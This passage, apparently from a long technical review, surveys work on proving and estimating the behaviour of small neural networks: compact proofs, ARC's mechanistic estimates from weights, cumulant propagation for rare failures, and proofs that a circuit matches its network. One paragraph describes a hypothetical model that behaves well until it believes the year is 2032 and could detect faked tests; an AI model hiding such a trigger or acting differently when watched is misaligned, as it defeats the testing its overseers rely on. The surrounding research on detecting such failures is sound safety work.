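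The researchers found that the attention score rises steadily with the size of the number. An increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4 on average. If the input is one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets about 53 per cent of the weight. If the other three are 40s, the 50 gets nearly all of it. The output path then copies whichever number has the weight. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and all four numbers are that small in only one input in 7,000. The direct path contributes almost nothing.

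Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies for these networks: a brute-force proof, one they call cubic, and 100 that take less compute and combine a few shortcuts in different ways.

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which Gross told Filan takes only a minute or so. Each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by 64, so with ten numbers instead of four, the same computer would need more than 100,000 years.

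The cubic proof escapes this growth. Take the sequence 50, 20, 30, 10. The last number needs separate treatment because of the direct path, so keep the 50 and the 10 fixed and look at the two numbers in between. A wrong answer wins if the contributions in its favour outweigh those in favour of 50. The difference is a sum with one term for each number, so the result for a 20 and a 30 lies exactly halfway between the result for two 20s and the result for two 30s. If the network is right on 50, 20, 20, 10 and on 50, 30, 30, 10, it must also be right on the mixed sequence. (Order has a slight effect, and the proof assumes the least favourable order.)

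The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of these numbers, each with a few variants. Lengthening the sequences from four numbers to ten now makes the proof take only about six times as much computation. The bound drops to 95.3 per cent. This step requires surprisingly little understanding of the network. According to Gross, one only has to know that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number, and can treat everything else as error.

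The 100 remaining strategies avoid looping over three numbers at a time, which requires using more of the explanation. They group together all the numbers well below the maximum and assume that the most harmful of them is present. They replace the direct path with its worst value over all possible last numbers. Some also simplify the attention scores, which form a 64-by-64 table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. The rows are nearly identical, so these strategies can replace the table with a single list of 64 scores and a limit on the difference. The table is close to rank one, with a main component about 600 times as large as the next.

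| Proof | What it relies on | Operations to check | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | separate paths; one number gets the attention | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Best of the cheaper proofs | also: small numbers grouped, direct path at its worst | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Simplified attention | also: one list of scores replaces the table | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Simplified attention and direct path | also: fewer matrices multiplied together | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

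The last two proofs save no computation at this network size, but the computation needed for some of their steps grows more slowly as the network grows.

With 2²¹ operations, about two million, one could run the network on a few dozen inputs at most, which without any understanding would prove an accuracy of about 0.0002 per cent. Understanding the network raises that bound to 28.3 per cent, still low for a network that is almost always right.

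Gross and colleagues also tried to measure understanding directly, by counting how many numbers would still be needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions were exactly right. Brute force leaves 2³⁰, because it is a lookup table with 64 output values for each of 2²⁴ inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the proofs that take less compute leave 2¹² or 2¹³. This correlation between compute and the count is partly built in, since a proof that assumes more structure leaves fewer numbers free. A better test holds the proof strategy fixed and compares the 151 networks. Those whose attention table was closer to a single list of scores got tighter bounds for the same amount of compute. Even for the strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness explained only about 40 per cent of the variation in the bounds.

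### Structureless noise

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The attention table is the product of four matrices, and once the single list of scores is removed from it, the remainder looks like random numbers. Gross thinks deleting this remainder slightly improves the network, but a proof still has to show that the remainder does no harm.

A rough calculation shows why it is so hard to deal with. Each entry in a product of two matrices is a sum of many small terms. If 32 terms of size 0.01 have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.06. If they all have the same sign, the sum is 0.32. Someone who doesn't examine the individual terms has to assume 0.32, nearly six times the typical sum. Multiplying four matrices takes three such steps, which compound the overestimate to a factor of about 180.

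The trained networks behave the same way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of the small errors, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

Multiplying the matrices out avoids the problem and is computationally feasible even in a large network. It stops working when there are non-linear units between the matrices, because the number of cases then grows multiplicatively, as in branch and bound.

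Gross explained the difficulty to Filan with an analogy. Explaining how a person grows means describing the processes of growth, but proving that the person will grow also means ruling out every poison, including those that kill in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers mostly do the first job. In the proofs Gross has worked on, essentially all the work goes into accounting for the difference between the idealised mechanism and the real weights, and very little goes into checking the mechanism itself.

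Gross suggested that developers could fine-tune a network to shrink the noise, or rearrange its weights so that unrelated circuits overlap in a systematic way that is easier to bound. Gross also suggested that researchers could check a random sample of the entries in a matrix product and accept a guarantee that holds with high probability. ARC, which funded the max-of-K research, is developing estimates that don't rely on worst-case bounds.

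### Permutations and clock arithmetic

The next experiment tested two published explanations of how networks combine permutations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks on this task. Each network is given two rearrangements of five objects and must find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying both in succession. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had studied such networks and reached different conclusions about the algorithm. Wu and colleagues found additional structure in the weights that accounted for what both teams had seen.

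Their proof starts by building an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is so symmetrical that a single run gives the margin by which the right answer beats every wrong one, for all inputs. The program then bounds how far the real network's outputs can differ from the ideal ones. If the difference on an input is smaller than the margin, the real network must be right on that input too.

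This took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The bound was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, but 0 for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that a different 45 networks did not fit the explanation. In some of them, for instance, a set of weights that should have been constant varied. The bound averaged 91.7 per cent for the 55 networks that did fit and essentially 0 for the other 45, which brought the overall average to 50.4 per cent. The researchers also turned one of the earlier explanations into a proof, which gave a bound of 0 per cent for all 100 networks.

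In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network with ReLU units, which the max-of-K networks lack. The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59, much as a clock gives the remainder after division by 12. Earlier researchers had shown that it represents numbers as angles, but had treated its layer of 512 ReLU units as a black box. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. Each unit contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a wave-shaped curve, and the layer adds up these areas.

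From this they derived a limit on the layer's error without running it on every input. The computation needed is proportional to the number of parameters, which is about the minimum possible, since any check has to read each weight at least once. The limit is between 48 and 70 per cent of the integral's size, depending on the frequency of the wave, while the true error is between 3 and 5 per cent. Some rectangles are too big and others too small, and these errors largely cancel out, but nobody knows how to prove that with little computation. Yip and colleagues count this as a gap in their understanding. Gross said that whenever a proof could not be shortened further, there turned out to be something about the network that Gross had not understood.

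### Language models

All of these proofs were written by hand for one network design and one task, and writing one by hand for a language model would be infeasible. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a paper Gross contributed to, describes how to generate a proof automatically. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that represents the activity in all of a model's layers as a sum of a few "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. If features never affected one another, one could check each feature once instead of every text, which would require far fewer checks because there are far fewer features than texts.

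The proof goes through the model layer by layer, using the inequality

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ.

Here εₗ is the limit on the error after layer l, Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, and δₗ is the new error from describing that layer in terms of features. If every K were 3, ten layers could magnify an early error up to about 59,000 times.

The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They got meaningful bounds for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model. Much of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only 30 per cent of the total feature input to a typical neuron, and the rest counts as error in the proof. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised that share to 60 per cent, and it still reproduced the model's activity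 almost as well. The method covers only one type of layer so far, and a bound for the whole model would also have to cover attention.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used neural network verifiers to check interpretability tools. Researchers often study a language model using a simpler substitute, such as a sparse autoencoder, which is like a crosscoder for a single layer, or a transcoder, which imitates a layer's computation. Ladner and Althoff took a sentence, built a region containing versions of it with synonyms swapped in, and computed an upper bound on the difference between the substitute and the model within that region. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the bound grew in later layers. Adversarial attacks also found larger actual differences in those layers, so loose bounds can't fully explain the growth.

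Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind cut the certified difference by about 90 per cent. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they stay among the strongest when the wording changes. This may be partly because GPT-2's own prediction of the next word changes 21 per cent of the time when one word is replaced with a synonym. The guarantees are also local. Verifiers cannot yet carry a region through the whole model, so the researchers built a new region at each layer from sampled sentences.

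Other projects certify narrower claims. *BlockCert* (2025) attaches a certificate to each block of a transformer, and *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a logic solver to compare small circuits with a symbolic program. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends findings about attention from one input to a region around it.

### Is proof length a fair test of understanding?

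Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs and became a way of grading explanations. Interpretability researchers need such a method because the usual tests are easy to pass. In causal scrubbing, for example, researchers replace the activity in every part of the network that an explanation treats as irrelevant, then check whether the network still behaves the same way. The explanation "the whole network matters" passes this test perfectly, but it doesn't help make a proof compact, because the check would still take at least as much computation as brute force.

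Wu and colleagues give a more worrying example. Supporters of one of the earlier explanations of the permutation networks had backed it with experiments that altered the networks' internal activity. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results again supported the explanation.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a proof does not always provide understanding. The trace of a network's computation is already a formal proof of its output, but it is neither concise nor illuminating. Its companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), favours compact proofs as a test of explanations because they reward both accuracy and simplicity.

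The objection is that worst-case bounds give low scores to explanations that are good on average. A researcher might explain nearly everything a network does, leave only harmless noise unexplained, and get the same 0 per cent as someone who had explained nothing. The failed explanation of the permutation networks contained correct observations about individual neurons, but its score does not reflect them.

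The score also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. One trick in the max-of-K experiment applies to sums of two quantities that depend on the same variable. Suppose the first quantity is either 0 or 10, and the second is always its negative. The sum is always 0, but adding the two minimums gives −10. The trick is to move the shared variation into one of the quantities before taking minimums. It raised the bound from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same amount of computation. Using the trick well requires knowing which parts of the network barely vary, but the researchers knew this whether or not they used it.

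Wu and colleagues concede much of this. They reply that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound is not strong evidence against it. They add that turning an informal explanation into a proof is itself an informal step, and that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions about the explanation that scored 0. They recommend combining proofs with experiments on a network's internal activity, which are better at showing that an explanation is wrong than that it is right. Gross accepts that compact proofs are even more pessimistic than causal scrubbing, and that nearly all current interpretability research looks "horrible" by this standard. But Gross thinks the standard is meant for people who want guarantees, and that researchers who want to discover how networks work are doing decently.

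The permutation results suggest that a failed proof is more informative than this reply implies. Of the 55 networks without a bound of at least 95 per cent, 45 departed from the explanation. A low score shows that something is missing, but it takes a closer look to tell whether the gap is in the explanation or in the proof technique.

For someone who needs a guarantee for a particular module, the practical gains are still small. The permutation proof saves about a second and a half per network, but finding the explanation behind it took a research project. If a module has few possible inputs, running them all is simpler, and if it has a few continuous inputs, branch and bound already works well. Compact proofs would be most valuable for modules with too many inputs for either method, but those tend to have several non-linear layers, where noise is hardest to control.

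Gross does not expect compact proofs about large models as companies deploy them. They might become possible if developers were willing to retrain a model until it more closely matched the explanation of how it works. For most high-stakes uses, Gross would rather have an AI write an ordinary program and prove things about that program. Retraining is more realistic for a small module, and certified training already gives up some accuracy in a similar way to make the proof easier.

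## If a proof is out of reach, can failures be estimated from the weights?

A proof about a trained network has to allow for the worst effect the unexplained part of the weights could have, and this ruined many of the compact proofs. ARC concluded that proof is the wrong goal for large networks, and its researchers now try to calculate a best guess from the weights instead.

### Why ARC gave up on proof

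ARC set out its reasons in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The parts of a network affect one another in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with what the network does. A proof has to bound all of these effects, which means showing that no hidden pattern makes them add up to a large one. Mathematicians find it very hard to prove that a pattern is absent. One of ARC's examples is π. No one has proved that a tenth of its digits are zeros, but a tenth is the obvious estimate because no one knows of anything that favours one digit over another.

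ARC wants to treat networks in the same way. An estimate assumes that the parts of a network are unrelated except where someone has pointed out a connection, and it changes if someone later points out another. ARC tried this on the max-of-K network, roughly following the reasoning of the cubic proof but approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

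ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic, meaning that it is deduced from the network's structure rather than extrapolated from sample runs. The term has no formal definition, but *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) gives an example. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests that its average output is 0, but running it on a hundred inputs gives 1 every time. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct the estimate for those hundred inputs and leave it at 0 for the rest, because the analysis has given no reason to expect the other inputs to behave the same way.

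If the network does always output 1, this answer is badly wrong. ARC thinks such a regularity must have a cause in the weights, and that the estimator should have to find that cause before relying on the regularity. This rule makes sense for a network that might behave well only on the inputs people test, though it looks unreasonable for an ordinary one.

### Two ways to grade an estimate

ARC's more practical test compares a mechanistic estimate with random sampling. If a network is right on a fraction p of inputs, measuring p with N random runs gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. For a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, 10,000 runs typically give an answer within about 0.2 percentage points of the true figure, and halving that error takes four times as many runs. The mechanistic estimate passes if its squared error is no larger than sampling's for the same amount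 of computation. Any single estimate could be close by luck, so the comparison has to average over many networks.

The other test, surprise accounting, measures how much of a network's behaviour still looks like coincidence after an explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total is the surprise of the coincidences that the explanation itself relies on, plus the surprise that remains after accepting the explanation.

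ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads, which is 256 bits of surprise. One explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. This explanation takes 1 bit and reduces the surprise to about 106 bits, for a total of 107. A better explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. Checking every matching pair of gates, along with the final OR, takes 23 bits. No surprise remains, because "A or not A" is always true, so the total is 23 bits.

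ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the amount of selection that produced it. For instance, picking the best of 1,024 random networks is 10 bits of selection. Training selects far more strongly than that, by an amount that is hard to measure, so this test is harder to apply than the comparison with sampling.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's research now rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every network design has a mechanistic estimator whose squared error is no larger than that of random sampling with about the same amount of computing, provided the estimator is given a suitable explanation of the weights. The explanation can be roughly as long as the list of weights. It is an input to a program, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand it.

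This first version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore requires one explanation to work for a family of questions about the network, with the question picked at random. The principle also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the explanation. A stronger version adds that a program monitoring the training could build it in about the time the training takes. Neither version is a theorem, and neither is fully formal, because "mechanistic" has no definition yet.

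The argument for the conjecture is that any gap between a naive estimate and the truth must come from either a cause or a short list of coincidences. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49 per cent of inputs when the naive estimate is 50 per cent. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. The cause may be that several gates share the same inputs, which the explanation can include. Or only the first ten bits may matter, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify those ten bits, and the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations, which gives the exact answer with about a tenth of the runs.

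In that example the gain is modest. It can be enormous for rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once, each has a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of the catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Someone sampling the whole system would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it once. Estimating each condition separately takes about a million runs, or three million in all, according to ARC. (A million runs would show each condition only about once, so a decent estimate would take perhaps a hundred times as many, which is still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.)

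The estimate relies on the three conditions being independent. If they had a common cause and always occurred together, the probability of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The estimator therefore has to derive their independence from the weights, and an overlooked connection would make the system look much safer than it is.

### Ten parameters, fully explained

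The ten-parameter network in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, shows how well the approach can work. The network reads two numbers, x₁ and then x₂, and has to report the position of the smaller one. It has two ReLU units, which it updates after each number, and two output scores, one for each position. Let D be the score for position 2 minus the score for position 1, so the network picks position 2 when D is positive.

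ARC also wrote a version by hand, which is easier to follow. Once it has read both numbers, one unit holds ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and the other holds ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The output weights combine them into

D = 2(x₁ − x₂),

which is positive exactly when x₂ is smaller, so this version is always right.

Training found the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but with uneven sizes. Since the network has no biases, the places where a unit switches on or off form rays from the origin. These rays cut the plane of possible inputs into six wedges, and within each wedge

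D = a₁x₁ − a₂x₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are positive numbers that differ from wedge to wedge.

In four of the wedges, only one unit is on at the end. There a₁ and a₂ can be quite different, but the difference never changes the answer. For example, one of these wedges contains inputs where x₁ and x₂ are both positive and x₂ is well above x₁. In that wedge a₂ is the larger coefficient, so a₂x₂ must exceed a₁x₁, and D is correctly negative.

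The other two wedges lie along the diagonal line x₁ = x₂, and both units are on there. The network is perfect in these wedges only if a₁ and a₂ are equal. They agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The network therefore changes its answer along a line that is tilted from the diagonal by about 1/4,096 of a radian, and it is wrong in the sliver between the two lines. There is one sliver in each diagonal wedge. The inputs follow a bell curve that favours no direction, so the error rate is the slivers' share of a full circle:

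(2/4,096)/2π ≈ 1/13,000.

Measuring this rate takes tens of thousands of runs, while the calculation takes a handful of operations.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1, accounts for 14 bits. Checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer wedges adds 4. The biggest coincidence is that the coefficients are nearly equal in the two diagonal wedges, which adds 11 bits per wedge. ARC thinks training plausibly applied about 40 bits of selection, since it probably had to push those coefficients together, so ARC regards the network as fully understood.

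However, this method checks the wedges one by one. The number of such regions can grow exponentially as a network gets deeper, which is also a problem for branch and bound.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network ARC analysed has 32 parameters. It finds the position of the second-largest of three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to cover several regions with one calculation. Their estimates were about as efficient as sampling, and they believe they more or less understand the network. They could also write a network by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

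The 432-parameter network does the same job for ten numbers and has 16 neurons. Its nearly isolated pair of neurons has values P and Q, whose sum is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. When a new number x arrives, P becomes P + Q, and Q becomes ReLU(x − P − Q), using the old values of both. For the sequence 3, 5, 4, the pair (P, Q) goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0).

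ARC then added three more neurons to this circuit. One holds the running maximum minus the latest number. The other two hold similar differences, but each leaves one recent number out of the maximum. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. The new maximum is then the second-largest number, which the network has to find. ARC extended this idea by building its own 22-neuron network with all ten "leave-one-out" maxima. It is 99 per cent accurate, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained network.

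That gave ARC an explanation of a better, handmade network, but not of the trained one it had set out to explain. The researchers couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one, and they hadn't worked out how much error came from treating small weights as zero. As a result, they couldn't use what they had learned to estimate the 95.3 per cent.

A reader of the post soon got a little further by modelling four of the neurons, three of which ARC had already described. The model treats each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one arrived. It explains 99 per cent of the variation in the four neurons' activity overall and about 95 per cent in some subsets. The reader hadn't yet examined ten of the other neurons or found how the network tracks the second-largest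 number's position.

ARC challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy at least as efficiently as random sampling does. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggested adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered versions. ARC said that at least matching sampling's efficiency on most of AlgZoo's larger networks would be a major breakthrough. Nobody appears to have met the challenge since. In late May 2026, four months after releasing AlgZoo, ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that good estimates for trained networks were hard to design "even for tiny models".

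### Wide networks with random weights

ARC made more progress by leaving training out of the problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The task is to estimate a network's average output when its inputs follow independent bell curves.

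Their method, cumulant propagation, follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network. The two-unit network that served to illustrate branch and bound shows the first step. Its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2. Applying ReLU to a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ gives an average of σ/√(2π), so each unit averages about 0.56 and y averages about 1.13. The calculation is exact apart from rounding, and it doesn't require running the network on any input.

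A second layer is harder because the outputs of ReLU units don't follow bell curves and are not independent. The algorithm therefore tracks all cumulants up to an order K. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order ones are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order ones are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one, for example by being lopsided. The algorithm updates the cumulants at each multiplication by weights, approximates the effect of each ReLU, and reads off the average at the end.

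The approximation improves with the network's width n, the number of neurons in each layer. In a wide random network, two different neurons are only weakly related, with a typical covariance of about 1/√n, so the neglected terms are small. A neuron's relation to itself does not weaken with width, so the algorithm has to treat it separately. With this and one other correction, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. When Wu and colleagues removed both corrections, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

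They proved that the best version is faster than sampling by a factor of about n. A single run takes about n² multiplications per layer, and sampling needs 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε², so its total computation grows as n²/ε², while their algorithm's grows as n/ε². The theorem covers an average over random networks of fixed depth, requires ε² to be no more than about 1/n², and assumes smooth polynomial functions in place of ReLU. It also ignores constant factors, so it doesn't show how wide a network has to be before the algorithm is faster than sampling.

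The researchers therefore tested it on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples to establish the right answers. With four hidden layers, the best algorithms beat sampling across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. They typically needed between a tenth and a hundredth of the computation for the same error, and sometimes less. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. These figures count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, they had not been seriously optimised for hardware.

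### Rare events

Wu and colleagues also replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's input exceeds 3, which makes the average output the probability of a rare event. They gave the algorithm about as much computing as 5,695 sample runs. That many runs will usually include no events much rarer than 1 in 5,695, and below that rate sampling does worse on average than answering zero. The algorithm's typical error was under 30 per cent for events 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695, or about 1 in 570,000. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695, or about 1 in 57 million.

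It can do this without anything exceeding 3 during the calculation, because it estimates the shape of the distribution, which determines how much of it lies beyond 3. ARC cares about the method because a developer might never see a dangerous failure during testing, but changed conditions could later make it common. If training could use an estimate of the failure's probability, it could reduce that probability before the failure ever happened. Wu and colleagues used such estimates to train a very small network to imitate another one, and it worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

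An earlier experiment on trained language models went less well. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests on transformers with one to four layers. The task was to estimate the probability that a model's top prediction would be one particular word, such as "tree", when that probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The best method that used the model's internals split its final internal state into two parts, assumed that the parts were independent, and combined every first part with every second part, so a thousand runs gave a million artificial examples. This beat plain sampling, but both did worse than importance sampling, which picks inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for having done so.

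Importance sampling needs some way to find inputs that trigger the failure, or at least come close. Hilton described a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. A tester would have to fake a convincing 2032, and a capable model might detect the inconsistencies. Someone reading the weights might find the check for the year directly. But that is still a hope, and in the experiment the method that looked for triggering inputs performed best.

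### What depth does to the estimates

The errors in cumulant propagation build up from layer to layer. At width 256 and eight hidden layers, the most compute-intensive version that Wu and colleagues tried was already worse than sampling. They conjecture that the squared error grows roughly as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width, so the method needs networks much wider than they are deep.

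In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd made this weakness the subject of a public competition. The first scored phase used random networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. Contestants could use any method, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best ones tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey that a participant compiled with AI help, cites measurements in which the error of ARC's third-order method grew about threefold, then eightfold, then twelvefold as the depth was repeatedly doubled, and the method was unstable at 32 layers. Some entrants still used calculations from the weights to decide which neurons needed sampling, and others used them to cancel part of the random error in the samples.

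The survey covers only published methods, and the leading entrants hadn't published theirs. For the second phase, which closed in October, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant propagation a better chance.

This trade-off is unfavorable for small modules. The ACAS Xu networks have about 50 units in each of six layers, which makes them far narrower for their depth than the networks on which the method did best. Wu and colleagues list narrow networks as an open problem.

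### Why training breaks the method

Useful networks are trained, and this matters more than their depth or width. Cumulant propagation can ignore high-order cumulants when the weights are random, because those cumulants are then small, but training may make a few of them large. For example, a network that detects a particular combination of five features depends on how those five behave together, which averages and covariances might not capture at all.

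ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The next step would be a program that updates the explanation after each step of training, recording which high-order relations have begun to matter. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that the methods for random networks apply again. ARC has made partial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. For structured networks in general, one of its researchers admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that the team doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

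The same essay explains why ARC wants to watch the training instead of studying the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analyzing the weights alone would be hopeless, but a record of the training could still show where each piece of structure came from. A company buying a finished module might therefore need the supplier's training record as well as the weights.

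### How far an estimate can be trusted

An estimate guarantees nothing, which is the most obvious objection to relying on one. ARC accepts this, but replies that guarantees for large networks are not available anyway. It hopes to make estimates robust by searching thoroughly for structure, and eventually to show that they are accurate on average over the random choices made in training. Even then, a method that is accurate on average could be wrong about the particular module someone wants to check.

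The comparison of squared errors leaves out an advantage of sampling. The rule of three gives a margin of error that holds whatever is inside the network, for inputs like the ones tested, and a mechanistic estimate comes with no such margin. Wu and colleagues knew how accurate their estimates were only because they could check them against 17 billion samples. Nobody can make that check for a failure too rare to sample, so the estimate would have to rest on how well the method had done elsewhere.

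The other main objection is that good explanations may exist but be too hard to find. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) separates the question of whether explanations exist from how hard they are to find. Christiano, ARC's executive director, thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has an explanation, since mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result they have studied. Christiano gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. The argument for this second claim is that people found mathematical patterns by hand and then explained them by hand. Gradient descent finds the patterns in neural networks, so perhaps it can find the explanations too.

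This analogy is suggestive, but mathematicians choose which patterns to work on, and they may have favoured ones they could explain. The 432-parameter network is a less encouraging example, because training found its weights automatically, but several researchers put substantial effort into explaining them and failed.

It is also hard to decide which regularities need an explanation. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of its training text, and the weights contain no deeper reason. But if researchers could accept any regularity as a brute fact, they might also accept "this model behaves well in tests", which is what they should be investigating. ARC's answer is to learn about the world from samples, because nature has not been optimised to look good to people, but to deduce the network's own behaviour from its weights. ARC has done little concrete work on this so far.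 The problem matters less for a controller whose inputs are a few physical quantities than for a guard that reads users' messages.

If finding explanations did take as much computing as training, building a system would take twice the computing. ARC calls that a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe, and for a small module it would be trivial. But sampling a small module also takes little computing. A billion runs of a 13,000-parameter network take about 26 trillion operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. If a program can check the answers, sampling can therefore measure failure rates down to around one in a hundred million without anyone understanding the network. Estimates from the weights would be most useful for failures rarer than that, but mistakes in those estimates would also be the hardest to detect.

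## How can part of a larger network be shown to be separable?

Bound propagation, compact proofs and estimates from the weights all need a module with a clear boundary. A standalone controller has one by design. For a part inside a larger network, someone first has to show that it performs its function without relying on the rest of the network, and that the rest can't interfere with it.

### The usual test

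The usual test of a circuit resembles causal scrubbing. Researchers run the network on sample inputs and overwrite the activation (the output) of every component outside the circuit, which is called patching. The new value can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. If the network's output barely changes, they call the circuit faithful.

The two-unit network that illustrated branch and bound shows how little a pass can mean. Its output is

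y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose someone suspects that only the first unit matters, sets the second to zero, and tries the inputs (0.2, 0.5), (−0.5, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3). The second unit already outputs zero on all three, so the circuit matches the network exactly on them. But on (1, −1) the network outputs 2 and the circuit outputs 0. The outputs also differ close to the tested input (0.3, 0.3). At (0.4, 0.2), the network outputs 0.8 and the circuit outputs 0.6.

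The choice of replacement value also causes problems. A component may never output zero in normal use, and a set of averages may be a combination that no real input produces. The test then measures how the circuit behaves in a situation that never occurs in practice.

### Proofs that a circuit matches its network

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces tests on sample inputs with proofs over continuous regions of inputs. Ordinary verifiers check one network at a time, so the researchers combine a copy of the circuit and the full network into a single network, which they call a siamese encoding. Both receive the same input, and the researchers fix the components missing from the copy at zero. They then use the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance.

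In the two-unit example, the outputs differ by ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The tolerance is 0.1, and each input can move by up to 0.1. Around (0.2, 0.5), x₁ − x₂ is at most −0.1, so the outputs are always equal and the circuit passes. Around (0.3, 0.3), the outputs can differ by 0.2, which exceeds the tolerance, so the circuit fails.

The verifier must also prove a second guarantee, that the circuit's output stays close to the right one whichever nearby image supplies the replacement values for activations outside the circuit. The encoding has the circuit run on one image and the full network on a slightly different one, and it copies the outside activations from the full network into the circuit. With a third copy of the network, the verifier can check both guarantees together.

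To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start from the whole network and go through its components one by one, dropping each if the rest still passes a check. They compared two versions of this search on four image networks. One checks only three sample images, and the other requires a proof from α,β-CROWN that covers every image within a small distance of those three. The components are neurons in the digit network and filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image) in the other three.

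| Network | Components | Circuit size, sampling | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole region | Circuit size, with proof | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
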